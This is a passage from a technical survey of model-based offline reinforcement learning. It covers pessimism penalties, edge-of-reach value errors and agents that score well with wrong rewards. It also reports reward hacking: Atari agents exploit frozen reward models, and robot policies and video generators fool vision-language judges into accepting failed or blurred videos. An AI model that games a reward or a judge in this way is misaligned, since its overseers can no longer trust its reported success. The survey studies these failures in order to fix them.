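Kidambi and colleagues varied the threshold for unknown actions on the hopper. The table gives each threshold as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the recordings.

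| Threshold | Return in the pessimistic model | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1315 | 2082 |
| 0.2 | 2480 | 3244 |
| 0.5 | 3075 | 3360 |
| 1 | 3543 | 3596 |
| 5 | 3246 | 3028 |
| None | 3656 | 2810 |

A strict threshold produces a mediocre policy whose return the model underestimates. Without a threshold, the policy has the highest return in the model, but that return is 846 points above its actual return.

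### Later changes to the penalty

Later methods introduced pessimism in other ways. COMBO (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) trains the value function to give lower values to imagined states and actions and higher values to recorded ones, so it needs no explicit error estimate. RAMBO (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) makes the model itself pessimistic by training it to fit the recordings while also lowering the current policy's value. Where the recordings don't determine the outcome, the model then predicts a bad one.

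MOBILE (Sun and colleagues, 2023) went back to subtracting a penalty, but it measures how much the ensemble's members disagree about the value that follows an action rather than about the next state. A small disagreement about the next state therefore produces a large penalty only where it changes the value, provided the value function has learned the difference. In 2026, HaWMPO applied pessimism more directly to false rewards by marking down successes in rollouts that look hallucinated.

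### A walking robot trained on recordings

Li and colleagues used MOPO's penalty to train a policy for a real robot, ANYmal D. Their model of the robot's motion, RWM-O, has five prediction heads and predicts each step from the previous 32 steps (0.64 seconds). The penalty is $\lambda$ times the variance of the heads' mean predictions. The policy trains on 4,096 imagined robots at once, each running for 100 steps per update. These rollouts are far longer than MOPO's, so errors have more time to build up.

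In tests with different penalties, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 or less gave high imagined rewards, but the resulting policies collided with things or failed to walk. With 2.0 or more, the robot mostly stood still or made small, useless movements. With 1.0, the robot walked. On simulated walking tasks, policies trained with the penalty also did better than those trained without it. The difference was smaller for a robot arm, where good data coverage made up for the lack of a penalty.

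For the real-world test, the robot walked around a fenced-off area of the map for about an hour, following random speed commands, and recorded 180,000 transitions. Li and colleagues trained a policy on offline data from the robot and show it running on the hardware in a video, but they report no score.

Their appendix qualifies the paper's claim of learning without a physics simulator. With real recordings alone, the penalty wasn't enough for fully stable training. The recordings contained no contact labels, but the reward formula subtracts a point for every unwanted knee contact. Li and colleagues therefore suggest adding simulated data that include contacts. The formula is handwritten, but it takes predicted contacts as an input, and the penalty covers only disagreement about the robot's motion. Errors in predicting contacts therefore cause the kind of reward error that the derivation leaves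 out.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

An example shows why the useful range of $\lambda$ can be narrow. Suppose the cup robot has three plans with these predicted rewards and error estimates per step.

| Plan | Predicted reward | Real reward | $u$ | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady walking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
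| A new, faster walk | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hovering cup | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |

The planner picks the faster walk, which is the best real plan, only if $\lambda$ is between about 0.67 and 1.58. Below that range it chooses the hovering cup, and above it the robot keeps its usual walk. If the models agreed more about the hovering cup, so that its $u$ were also 0.2, no $\lambda$ would lead to the faster walk, because the hovering cup would score higher at every setting. Only a penalty strong enough to rule out both plans would avoid the false reward.

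Strong pessimism can also hide a useless reward predictor. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in offline datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On the hopper, the resulting policies often did much better than the policy that had collected the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards. This happens because pessimism keeps an agent within its data, and the data often show mostly sensible behaviour. In a small grid world, for example, recordings ended early if the agent touched lava but could go on indefinitely once it had reached a key. A pessimistic agent preferred the long recordings and learned to reach the key with all three wrong rewards.

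The experiments used other algorithms, but the theory also covers MOPO and MOReL. A good benchmark score for a pessimistic agent is therefore weak evidence that its reward predictor works. The paper recommends training on wrong rewards as a control, which shows how much of the score comes from the data. It also warns that if the recordings show mostly bad behaviour, strong pessimism can make the agent behave badly even with the correct reward.

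The early studies used the real environment to choose their settings. Yu and colleagues searched over values of $\lambda$ and rollout lengths and reported the best final performance. Kidambi and colleagues set MOReL's parameters using real rollouts, and their advice to increase the pessimism when the model overestimates the policy's return requires knowing the real return. This is easy in a simulator, but it defeats much of the purpose of learning offline for a robot that can't safely try out policies. One could instead test each policy in a second model trained on held-out recordings, as Jiang and colleagues did to choose a discount factor, but that model may make the same mistakes about states that no recording contains.

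## Tests of what pessimism fixes

A penalty can raise an agent's real return without doing what it was designed to do. The theory behind MOPO and MOReL treats training inside a model as ordinary reinforcement learning in a slightly wrong environment, so a penalty is needed only because the model has errors. One test is to give the agent a perfect model. If the theory holds in practice, performance should improve or stay the same.

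### Replacing the learned model with the true one

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on D4RL's simulated robots by replacing the learned model's next states and rewards with the simulator's. They left the rest of the procedure unchanged. When the model is exact, there is no disagreement within an ensemble, so the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE are all zero. The three methods then become the same procedure, so one set of runs tests all three.

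The table gives D4RL scores averaged over six training runs. "Medium" recordings come from one mediocre policy, "mixed" from many stages of training, and "medium-expert" from a mediocre policy and an expert. RAVL is the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Recordings | MOBILE, learned model | Same method, true model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
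| Cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With a perfect model, the score fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets and by 22% and 31% on two more, so model errors can't explain these drops.

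### States at the edge of reach

The cause is the short rollouts that these methods use to keep errors from building up. Sims and colleagues explain it with a diagram of four states, roughly as follows. Suppose every imagined rollout starts at A and lasts two steps. One goes from A to B to C, and another from A to C to D. No policy can get from A to D in a single step, so D appears only at the end of a rollout.

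For each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training moves the value of $s$ towards $r + \gamma \hat V(s')$. The step from C to D therefore uses D's value to correct C's, but D's own value is not corrected because no rollout contains a step that starts at D. C is also the last state in one rollout, but its value is corrected because the other rollout includes a step from C. D is an *edge-of-reach state*, meaning that some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it sooner.

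No data ever corrects the network's initial guess about the value of D. If D is worth 50 and the network guesses 500, the 450-point error raises the estimated value of C by about 446 points and that of A by about 441. Policy training then favours actions that lead to D. When there are many such states, it favours actions that lead to the ones the network overrates most, even if every imagined state and reward is correct.

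If the value function were a table with a separate entry for each state, D's value would stay at 500. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so raising C's value tends to raise D's too, which raises the target for C again. Suppose the network always values D 2% higher than C. If we ignore rewards, each update multiplies C's value by 0.99 × 1.02, so after 1,000 updates it is about 17,000 times as large. This feedback is probably why the value estimates in the D4RL experiments grew without limit.

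Sims and colleagues tested the explanation on a small task in which a point moves around a plane. The agent had the exact model, but its rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training, and then the policy began to head for places where it had no data. After about 160 rounds it started reaching edge-of-reach states, and performance collapsed. The final policy ignored the reward. When they supplied the correct values at the edge-of-reach states alone, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task. This is their best evidence, because the correction changed only the suspected cause.

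### Whether false rewards were to blame

The collapse with a perfect model shows that short rollouts can ruin training, but not that they are the main problem when the model is learned. To test whether they are, Sims and colleagues trained agents in learned models without any penalty and looked at the rewards in the rollouts.

The value estimates rose above 10<sup>10</sup>. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value can be at most 100 times the largest reward, so false rewards would have to be around 10<sup>8</sup> per step to explain these estimates. The average predicted reward stayed below 10 and was no higher than the true reward: 4.89 against 5.01 for the cheetah, 2.37 against 2.44 for the hopper, and 3.96 in both cases for the walker. Rewards of about 4 per step would give a value of about 400.

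This rules out false rewards as the cause of the explosion, but it is weaker evidence about whether an agent with sensible value estimates would exploit the reward predictor. Once the network values some distant state at 10<sup>10</sup>, a false reward of a few points barely affects the policy, so training gives the agent almost no incentive to exploit reward errors. A few false rewards could also fail to show up in an average.

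Sims and colleagues conclude that existing penalties work mainly by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recordings, where a model also tends to be uncertain, so a penalty on model error lowers the value of heading toward them. In three datasets, MOPO's penalty had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.49 with the disagreement among value functions that marks edge-of-reach states. Even at 0.49, the two measures share only about a quarter of their variance, so this explanation is plausible but not proven. They also acknowledge that learned models are highly accurate on these benchmarks, and that model errors could matter more elsewhere.

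In a further test on the walker, Sims and colleagues blended the learned model with the true one in steps, and MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate. This failure could matter in practice even if nobody with a perfect model would keep rollouts short, because a team that improves its model gradually may not notice when its penalty has become too small to hide the problem.

### A pessimistic value function

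Their remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), moves the pessimism from the model to the value function. It trains $N$ value functions, usually 10, and uses the lowest of their estimates as the target for each:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i(s',\pi(s')).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(s')$ is the policy's action in the next state. The value functions give mostly similar estimates for states where training has corrected them, but their estimates differ at edge-of-reach states, where each still depends on its random initialization. The minimum across the value functions is therefore low at those states. An extra term in the loss keeps the value functions diverse.

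*Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (2024) describes MOBILE as another method that penalises uncertain values. But MOBILE's value estimates differ only because its models predict different next states, so its penalty disappears when the model is exact. RAVL's value functions, by contrast, can give different estimates for a state that the model predicts perfectly.

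With the true model, RAVL averaged 96.0 over the nine datasets in the table, while the procedure without a penalty averaged 38.5. With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 over 12 datasets, slightly below MOBILE's 80.0, although RAVL had no penalty for model error.

The results from camera images are less consistent. Sims and colleagues added RAVL to an offline version of DreamerV2, and the average score rose only from 35.5 to 37.6, with large differences between training runs. RAVL helped most on narrow recordings, as the explanation predicts, and lowered the score on mixed ones. They also kept a penalty for model disagreement in these tests because removing it made the results worse. Correcting edge-of-reach values therefore doesn't seem to be enough for latent world models.

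### Longer rollouts without a penalty

If short rollouts cause the overestimates, longer ones should reduce them. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) built an agent called NEUBAY on this idea in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. The target for an $H$-step rollout weights the value estimate at its end by $\gamma^H$. With a discount factor of 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256, so the target for a long rollout depends mostly on predicted rewards.

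NEUBAY subtracts no penalty. Each rollout uses one member of an ensemble, and the policy has memory so it can infer during an episode which member is generating the rollout. Rollouts typically lasted 64 to 512 steps. On 33 datasets, NEUBAY did about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values.

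These results, from a different algorithm, support the account of short rollouts with learned models. Model errors still need attention, because NEUBAY cuts off a rollout when its models disagree too much. A target that depends mostly on predicted rewards is also more sensitive to errors in the reward predictor. Ni and colleagues learn the rewards but assume that the rule for ending episodes is known, so the experiments don't test a termination predictor.

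### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also raise an agent's score by keeping it close to good recorded behavior. In the survival-instinct study, Li and colleagues found this effect in agents trained with zero, random and negated rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents, using five offline methods on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark.

The table shows D4RL scores for ATAC, one of the more pessimistic methods.

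| Recordings | Score of the recordings | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, mixed | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the hopper's medium recordings, all three false rewards led to better policies than the true one. The recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average, while the agents with false rewards stayed up for nearly the full 1,000. A hopper's episode ends when it falls, so the long recordings also have high returns, and an agent that tries to stay within its data for as long as possible learns to hop well.

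The mixed recordings contain many ways to stay upright, so an agent needs the reward to choose among them. Every cheetah recording lasts 1,000 steps, whether the cheetah runs well or badly, so an agent can stay within the data without running fast. On these recordings, ATAC with false rewards did worse than the average recording.

The result also depends on how the data represent the ends of episodes. If a recording marks a fall as the end of an episode, the agent can treat falling as a safe state where it remains forever. With negated rewards, falling would even increase the agent's total reward, because it would stop the negative rewards. Li and colleagues therefore deleted the falls from the hopper and walker data before training on false rewards.

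They then tested the deletion by itself, keeping the true reward. ATAC's scores hardly changed on most datasets, but another method, CQL, dropped from 81.4 to 2.1 on the walker's medium recordings, about the same as its score of 2.0 with zero rewards. The missing endings were enough to cause this failure, but without this control, one might have blamed it on the false rewards.

In Meta-World, Li and colleagues instead ended episodes on success. A successful arm then counts as staying at the goal forever, while a failed attempt runs out after 500 steps. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 83–92% with false ones, compared with 58% for imitation. On drawer opening, it succeeded 35–69% of the time with false rewards, compared with 72% with the true reward and 88% for imitation. This advantage generally disappears in the original benchmark, where all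 recordings have the same length.

For every dataset and type of reward, Li and colleagues chose the strength of pessimism by testing up to four settings in the real task. The agents given false rewards therefore benefited slightly from the true reward.

Li and colleagues suggest measuring how much the data help by dividing the best possible score by the gap between that score and the worst result with a false reward. If the best score is 100, ATAC's ratio is 100/8.5 = 11.8 for the hopper's medium recordings and 100/59 = 1.7 for the cheetah's medium-expert ones. A high ratio means that scores on the benchmark barely distinguish a good reward predictor from a useless one.

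### Measurements that identify the error

Suppose a penalty raises the cup robot's real return from 10 to 45. The penalty may have kept the planner away from hovering cups, masked bad value estimates at the ends of rollouts, or kept the robot close to the sensible behavior in its recordings. We can't tell which from the final score, because it is the same in each case.

Replaying imagined actions in the simulator, as Berger and colleagues did, gives more information. Let $\hat s$ be the imagined state at some step and $s$ the real state after the same actions. The reward error then splits into two parts:

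$$\hat r(\hat s) - r(s) = \big[\hat r(\hat s) - \hat r(s)\big] + \big[\hat r(s) - r(s)\big].$$

If the reward predictor outputs 0.9 for the state the model predicts and 0.3 for the real state, and the real reward is 0.2, then 0.6 of the 0.7 error comes from scoring the wrong state and 0.1 from misjudging the real one. A penalty that prevents exploitation should shrink the gap between predicted and real reward. But splitting the error this way doesn't show what to repair. Talvitie's malformed explosion was a case of scoring the wrong state, yet a better reward predictor fixed it.

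Value estimates should be checked separately, which one can do by running the policy in the simulator from the last state of each rollout and comparing the return with the value function's estimate. Even without a simulator, one can check whether any estimate exceeds the largest reward times the effective horizon. Any such estimate must be wrong, and this check would have immediately revealed the exploding values in the D4RL experiments.

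The true-model test both corrects the model and removes the penalty. A further control could separate these changes by taking states and rewards from the simulator while still subtracting the penalty computed from the old ensemble. If the agent recovers, the penalty must have some effect other than correcting model errors.

Sims and colleagues also replaced states and rewards together. Swapping one predictor at a time would show which one causes the problem, but the result depends on the order of the swaps. Suppose the cup robot has the three plans from earlier sections: tilting the cup away from the camera, using the fast gait, whose risk of a fall is underestimated, and walking steadily.

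| Reward predictor | Termination predictor | Chosen plan | Predicted return | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | Tilted cup | 100 | 0 |
| Learned | True | Tilted cup | 100 | 0 |
| True | Learned | Fast gait | 66.9 | 16.8 |
| True | True | Steady walking | 50 | 50 |

Putting the learned termination predictor into the true model causes a 33-point drop, but correcting the predictor in the learned model changes nothing. In the learned model, the planner exploits the false reward first, which hides the termination error, so a test should make the swaps in both directions.

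Replacing the learned reward function with the true one can also make an agent worse. A function that is correct for real states, like Talvitie's handwritten reward function, may be wrong for imagined ones, and some imagined states, such as a hovering cup, have no true reward.

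## Fresh data, retrained predictors and limits on the policy

A penalty is meant to keep the planner away from the predictor's mistakes, but it does not correct them. An agent that can still act in the real environment can instead follow the bad plan, record what happens and retrain the predictor on the result.

### The correction loop

Suppose the cup robot tilts the cup away from the camera because its reward predictor wrongly predicts a reward of 1 per step. It spills the water and receives a real reward of 0. Adding these steps to the training data and retraining lowers the predicted reward for tilting. Once it drops below 0.5, steady walking scores higher and the robot stops tilting the cup. The same process corrects an underestimated risk of falling.

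The planner favors plans that the model overrates, which helps here because those plans take the robot to the states where the predictors need data. But the loop removes errors one at a time. Once it corrects the tilted cup error, the planner picks another overrated plan. If 30 plans falsely score above 50, the robot may fail 30 times before the planner chooses walking.

New data also can't fix a predictor whose inputs lack the relevant information. Suppose a tilted cup and a level one look identical to the robot's only camera. If the data contains 1,000 steps of fast walking with a level cup and a reward of 1, and 100 steps with a tilted cup and a reward of 0, the best prediction for both is about 0.91. More recordings from the same camera would only change this average, but adding a second camera that can see the tilt would solve the problem.

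Retraining on fresh data works slowly when rewards are rare, because few recordings show the predictor what it missed, and it may never correct an overlooked reward. Other mistakes are too damaging to make even once. A fall down the stairs would be a useful training example, but it might destroy the robot. With a fixed dataset, no fresh data can be collected to correct the predictor.

### A frozen reward model in Atari

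Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested what happens when a learned reward model stops receiving corrections. Their agent has no world model. It learns from real play in nine Atari games, but its rewards come from the reward model instead of the game score.

The reward model learns from comparisons. An annotator watches two clips of about 1.7 seconds each and picks the better one. If $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips, the model's probability that the annotator prefers the first is

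$$\hat P = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}} .$$

A lead of 2 points in predicted reward gives a 0.88 probability that the annotator will choose that option, and training adjusts the rewards to match the annotator's choices. In most runs, the annotator was a program that chose according to the true game reward. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest during training. The agent received no signal when an episode ended. In every game except Pong, the program's choices penalized the end of an episode, so the reward model had to learn that penalty too.

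Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The published training curves for these three games, which each show a single run, have the predicted return rising while the game score falls sharply.

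Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When it kept learning, the agent's exploits appeared in the clips, the annotator gave them low ratings, and the next update removed the false reward. Scores still dropped temporarily in some runs, especially when the labels contained errors. As in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, a reward model that had worked for one agent could fail for a new one. Dreamer 4 also optimises against a frozen reward predictor, which has the added problem of scoring generated states.

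Fresh labels help only if they are accurate. In *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*, agents trained on labels from human annotators did clearly worse than agents trained on the program's labels. The annotators tried to encourage promising behaviour, such as exploring in a particular direction, but the resulting rewards left the agent stuck repeating fruitless actions. Choosing which clips to label by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

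### Asking people about imagined behaviour

A person can also judge a plan before the agent carries it out. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in a method called ReQueST. The method learns a dynamics model from recordings and generates imagined trajectories, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Four networks learn to predict the labels, and each label has a fixed reward. In the navigation task below, these rewards were 1, 0 and −10, so a step with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe scored 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1.

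ReQueST searches for trajectories that are worth a user's time by solving

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_\tau\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is how plausible the trajectory is under the learned models. It uses four versions of $J$. One looks for the highest predicted reward, which is also what a planner looks for, so it tends to find the false positives that a planner would exploit. The others look for the lowest predicted reward, the most disagreement among the networks, and the least resemblance to trajectories that already have labels. A small $\lambda$ allows far-fetched trajectories.

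In the navigation task, a point has to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, during training and in the upper right, close to the trap, during the test. The first demonstrations covered only neutral ground and the goal, which lay up and to the right of the training start, so the reward model predicted high rewards even further in that direction. The search for high predicted rewards produced positions in the upper right corner, and the false reward disappeared after the user labelled them neutral. The final agent never entered the trap. When the user labelled only real behaviour from the training environment, the resulting agents failed 75% of the time.

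Reddy and colleagues designed this check to favour their method. They wrote the dynamics model by hand and let the search place the point anywhere, including inside the trap. All the experiments used programs in place of human users. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse. Navigation got worse without the search for disagreement, but not without the search for high rewards. In a car-racing game, the most useful queries were those with the lowest predicted reward. They showed the car leaving the road, which ordinary driving data rarely included.

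The method corrects the reward predictor but leaves the dynamics model unchanged. If the model shows the cup still full after a lunge that would really spill it, a user can correctly label the predicted picture "good" even though the real outcome would be bad. Talvitie's training on imagined states avoids this by using the reward from the real game, but it requires running the game alongside the model.

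### Limits on the policy

With a fixed dataset, a designer can instead limit how far the policy moves from the recorded behaviour. A common method first trains a policy $\pi_0$ to imitate the recordings, then subtracts a penalty based on KL divergence from the predicted return $\hat R$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb E_{\pi}[\hat R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) .$$

If the policy makes one choice among several plans, the solution is to choose each plan $a$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{\hat R(a)/\beta}$. Suppose the imitation policy tilts the cup once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise walks steadily, and that the predicted return is 100 for tilting and 50 for walking steadily. The new policy then tilts the cup 1% of the time with $\beta = 20$, 13% with $\beta = 10$, and 96% with $\beta = 5$.

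The penalty discourages a real improvement as strongly as a false one if both are equally rare in the recordings. It also gives little protection against false rewards for behaviour that is common in the recordings. When the penalty applies to single actions, small deviations add up. An average deviation of 0.1 per action comes to 10 over 100 actions, which is enough for the policy to concentrate on behaviour that the imitation policy would produce about once in 22,000 attempts.

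Dreamer 4 combines such a penalty with other safeguards. Hafner and colleagues first train two small networks on the Minecraft recordings. One predicts the player's actions and the other the task reward, each for the current step and the next eight. They then freeze the world model and reward predictor, keep a frozen copy of the imitation policy, and train the policy on imagined rollouts by minimising

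$$\mathcal L = \tfrac12\,\underset{A<0}{\text{mean}}\,\ln\pi \;-\; \tfrac12\,\underset{A\ge0}{\text{mean}}\,\ln\pi \;+\; 0.3\;\text{mean}\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) .$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of the action taken, and $A$ is the imagined return minus the value function's estimate. The loss uses only the sign of $A$, so at any one step a huge false reward affects the policy no more than one just large enough to make $A$ positive. Many small false rewards can still add up. The KL term is largest when the policy often takes actions that the imitation policy almost never takes. Hafner and colleagues chose this direction of the KL divergence to keep the policy within reasonable behaviour.

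They also withhold the task from the part of the model that predicts the next frame. The reward predictor needs the task as an input, for example finding a diamond, but the dynamics shouldn't depend on it. Otherwise the model could learn to generate diamonds when the task is to find them, whatever the player does.

Training in imagination improved on the imitation policy most clearly at the hardest milestones, so the policy could still improve within the limits. The result doesn't show how much each safeguard contributed. Hafner and colleagues list collecting a small amount of corrective data from the real game as one promising next step. This would restore part of the correction loop.

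### Robot policies trained in generated video

Several recent systems train robot policies in world models that generate video. The policy is usually a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the table" and outputs movements. The reward predictor, or judge, classifies the generated video as a success or a failure, and in some systems it is also the termination predictor.

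*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a success classifier trained on real attempts. The last clip of a successful attempt is a positive example, and earlier clips and clips from failed attempts are negative ones. The classifier slides an eight-frame window over each generated video and counts the attempt as a success if any window scores above a threshold.

This rule gives a failed attempt many chances to pass. If each of 200 windows had an independent 0.1% chance of being mistaken for a success, 18% of failures would count as successes. The real figure should be lower because neighbouring windows overlap, and Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold on validation data. They report F1 scores above 0.95 on every task, where F1 combines the share of successes found with the share of predicted successes that are correct. A classifier with a high F1 score can still make errors that the policy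 could exploit, and WMPO has no KL penalty to limit how far the policy changes. Zhu and colleagues removed the penalty to save memory and encourage new behaviour.

The training method can magnify a rare false success. It generates several attempts from the same start, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a share $p$ of the attempts count as successes, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. The advantage is 1 when half the attempts count as successes and 2.6 when one in eight does.

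WMPO also discards groups in which the classifier gives every attempt the same label, because they contain nothing to compare. Suppose that early in training every attempt fails, and the classifier wrongly accepts 2% of them. With groups of eight, the classifier correctly rejects every attempt in about 85% of groups, and training discards those groups. The remaining 15% each contain at least one failure that training rewards.

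### When the judge ends the episode

*World-Env* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model with a small trained network on top to estimate, at every step, the probability that the robot has completed the task. The rollout stops when this probability passes 0.5, and the final probability becomes the reward. A single error can therefore both produce a false reward and end the rollout wrongly. For example, if the model classifies a cup balanced on the edge of a table as a success, the rollout stops before the cup can fall.

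The table shows how the threshold affects the judge's accuracy.

| Threshold | Declared successes that were real | Real successes detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 66.7% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 76.4% | 92.8% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 92.8% |
| 0.6 | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| 0.8 | 90.0% | 64.2% |

At the chosen threshold of 0.5, about 13% of declared successes were false. All the figures fit a test of only 40 videos with 14 successes, which would make the 13% two false alarms out of 15. The share also depends on how often the policy succeeds. If it succeeded in only 5% of attempts, about 61% of the successes declared by the same judge would be false.

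A stricter threshold is the simplest safeguard. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model asked for a plain yes or no labeled too many failed attempts as successes, so it accepts an attempt only if the model's probability of "yes" is above 0.8. This substantially reduced false successes, but in World-Env's test the same threshold would have missed about a third of the real ones.

Xiao and colleagues also varied the judge and the world model's training data. One version of the world model learned only from successful human demonstrations. The other also learned from the policy's own attempts, including failures, in a simulator with random variations in the actions. The table gives average success rates over the four parts of LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks.

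| World model's training data | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | Untrained vision-language model | 64.8% |
| Successes only | With trained network | 65.9% |
| Successes and failures | Untrained vision-language model | 71.2% |
| Successes and failures | With trained network | 79.6% |

The policy succeeded 74.9% of the time before this training, so training in generated video made it worse unless Xiao and colleagues improved both the world model and the judge. Improving the judge alone recovered about one point of the loss, presumably because the judge was still evaluating videos that didn't show the real consequences of the robot's mistakes.

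The judge is also useful after training, because a robot that keeps moving after it finishes a task may undo its work. The 79.6% appears to come from tests in which the simulator reported success. When the robot relied on the judge to stop, the success rate in World-Env was 74.9%. The original policy, which had no judge and ran for the full time, dropped to 63.1%.

### Training the world model where the policy goes

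*Adversarial training* can prepare a world model for an optimiser. It changes recorded inputs slightly, in whichever direction makes the prediction worst, and trains the model to predict well anyway. In Agrawal and colleagues' maze tests, this reduced the gap between the model and the simulator for gradient planning. The method needs no new recordings, but it works only close to the existing ones. It can't reveal what happens after a lunge that nobody has recorded.

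Robot researchers mostly collect new attempts from the policy itself. Zhu and colleagues do this before training starts, because large robot datasets consist mainly of successes and a model trained on them simulates failures poorly. On four simulated tasks, 128 real attempts per task raised the average success rate from 33.6% to 47.1%, and 1,280 raised it to 57.6%. In a separate test on block stacking, they repeated the cycle, collecting 128 new attempts from the improved policy each time, and performance kept rising.

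In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also retrain the world model after the policy has changed. They show a case in which the model predicts a successful grasp but the real grasp fails. For each part of LIBERO, they trained the first world model on 1,500 attempts by the original policy. After training a new policy in that model, they collected another 1,000 attempts and refined the model on those.

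WoVR also starts some rollouts near moments when the current policy has failed, instead of at the beginning of the task. Like MBPO's short rollouts from real states, this leaves less time for errors to build up before the decisive contact.

Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, WoVR raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO reached 50.9% with the same number of real attempts. On the longest tasks, WMPO did not improve on the original 13.8%, while WoVR reached 35.8%. But WoVR also uses a different video model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second round of data.

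Two other systems are designed to make failures easier to recognise. *WorldGuide* (2026) trains its world model on many failures, then on matched pairs of successful and failed attempts that highlight what decided the outcome. *HaWMPO* bases its hallucination score on hand-designed signs, such as inconsistent depth or an arm that leaves its expected path. According to the paper, these signs may miss some kinds of hallucination.

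### Judges that accept the wrong video

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports reward hacking in a nut-assembly policy trained only on rewards from a vision-language judge. The judge often predicted success too early, and the policy learned to collect these false rewards. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses when the policy being trained was the video generator itself, not a planner inside it. Each action is a step in turning noise into a video, and the finished video receives the reward. The generator therefore learns to produce videos that the judge scores highly, without a robot policy choosing any movements.

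Li and colleagues describe four ways videos got inflated scores from two general-purpose judges. Some videos hid physical errors behind blur or shadow, and one of these scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. Others simplified the background, and one of these scored 0.80. In a third group the robot barely moved, yet one video got 2.76 out of 5 for matching the instruction. The last group broke physical laws, yet one video got 3.0 out of 5 for physics. The last two scores are middling, so they are better evidence that the judges scored too generously than that they were completely fooled.

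Their own judge first describes the video without seeing the instruction, which makes it less likely to report what should have happened. It then checks the description against a fixed list of requirements and grades task completion $T$, physical plausibility $P$ and visual quality $V$:

$$R = (0.7\,T + 0.2\,P + 0.1\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P) .$$

By this formula, a flawless video of a failed task would still get 0.3. A separate rule therefore sets the reward to 0 if the evidence shows failure, or if something essential isn't visible in the video. Under this rule, a flawless video of a robot standing still in a kitchen would get 0 if the judge recognises the failure. Li and colleagues developed the judge through 16 versions on the same 180 videos, and they say results on these videos don't show how well it handles new ones.

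### Results on real robots

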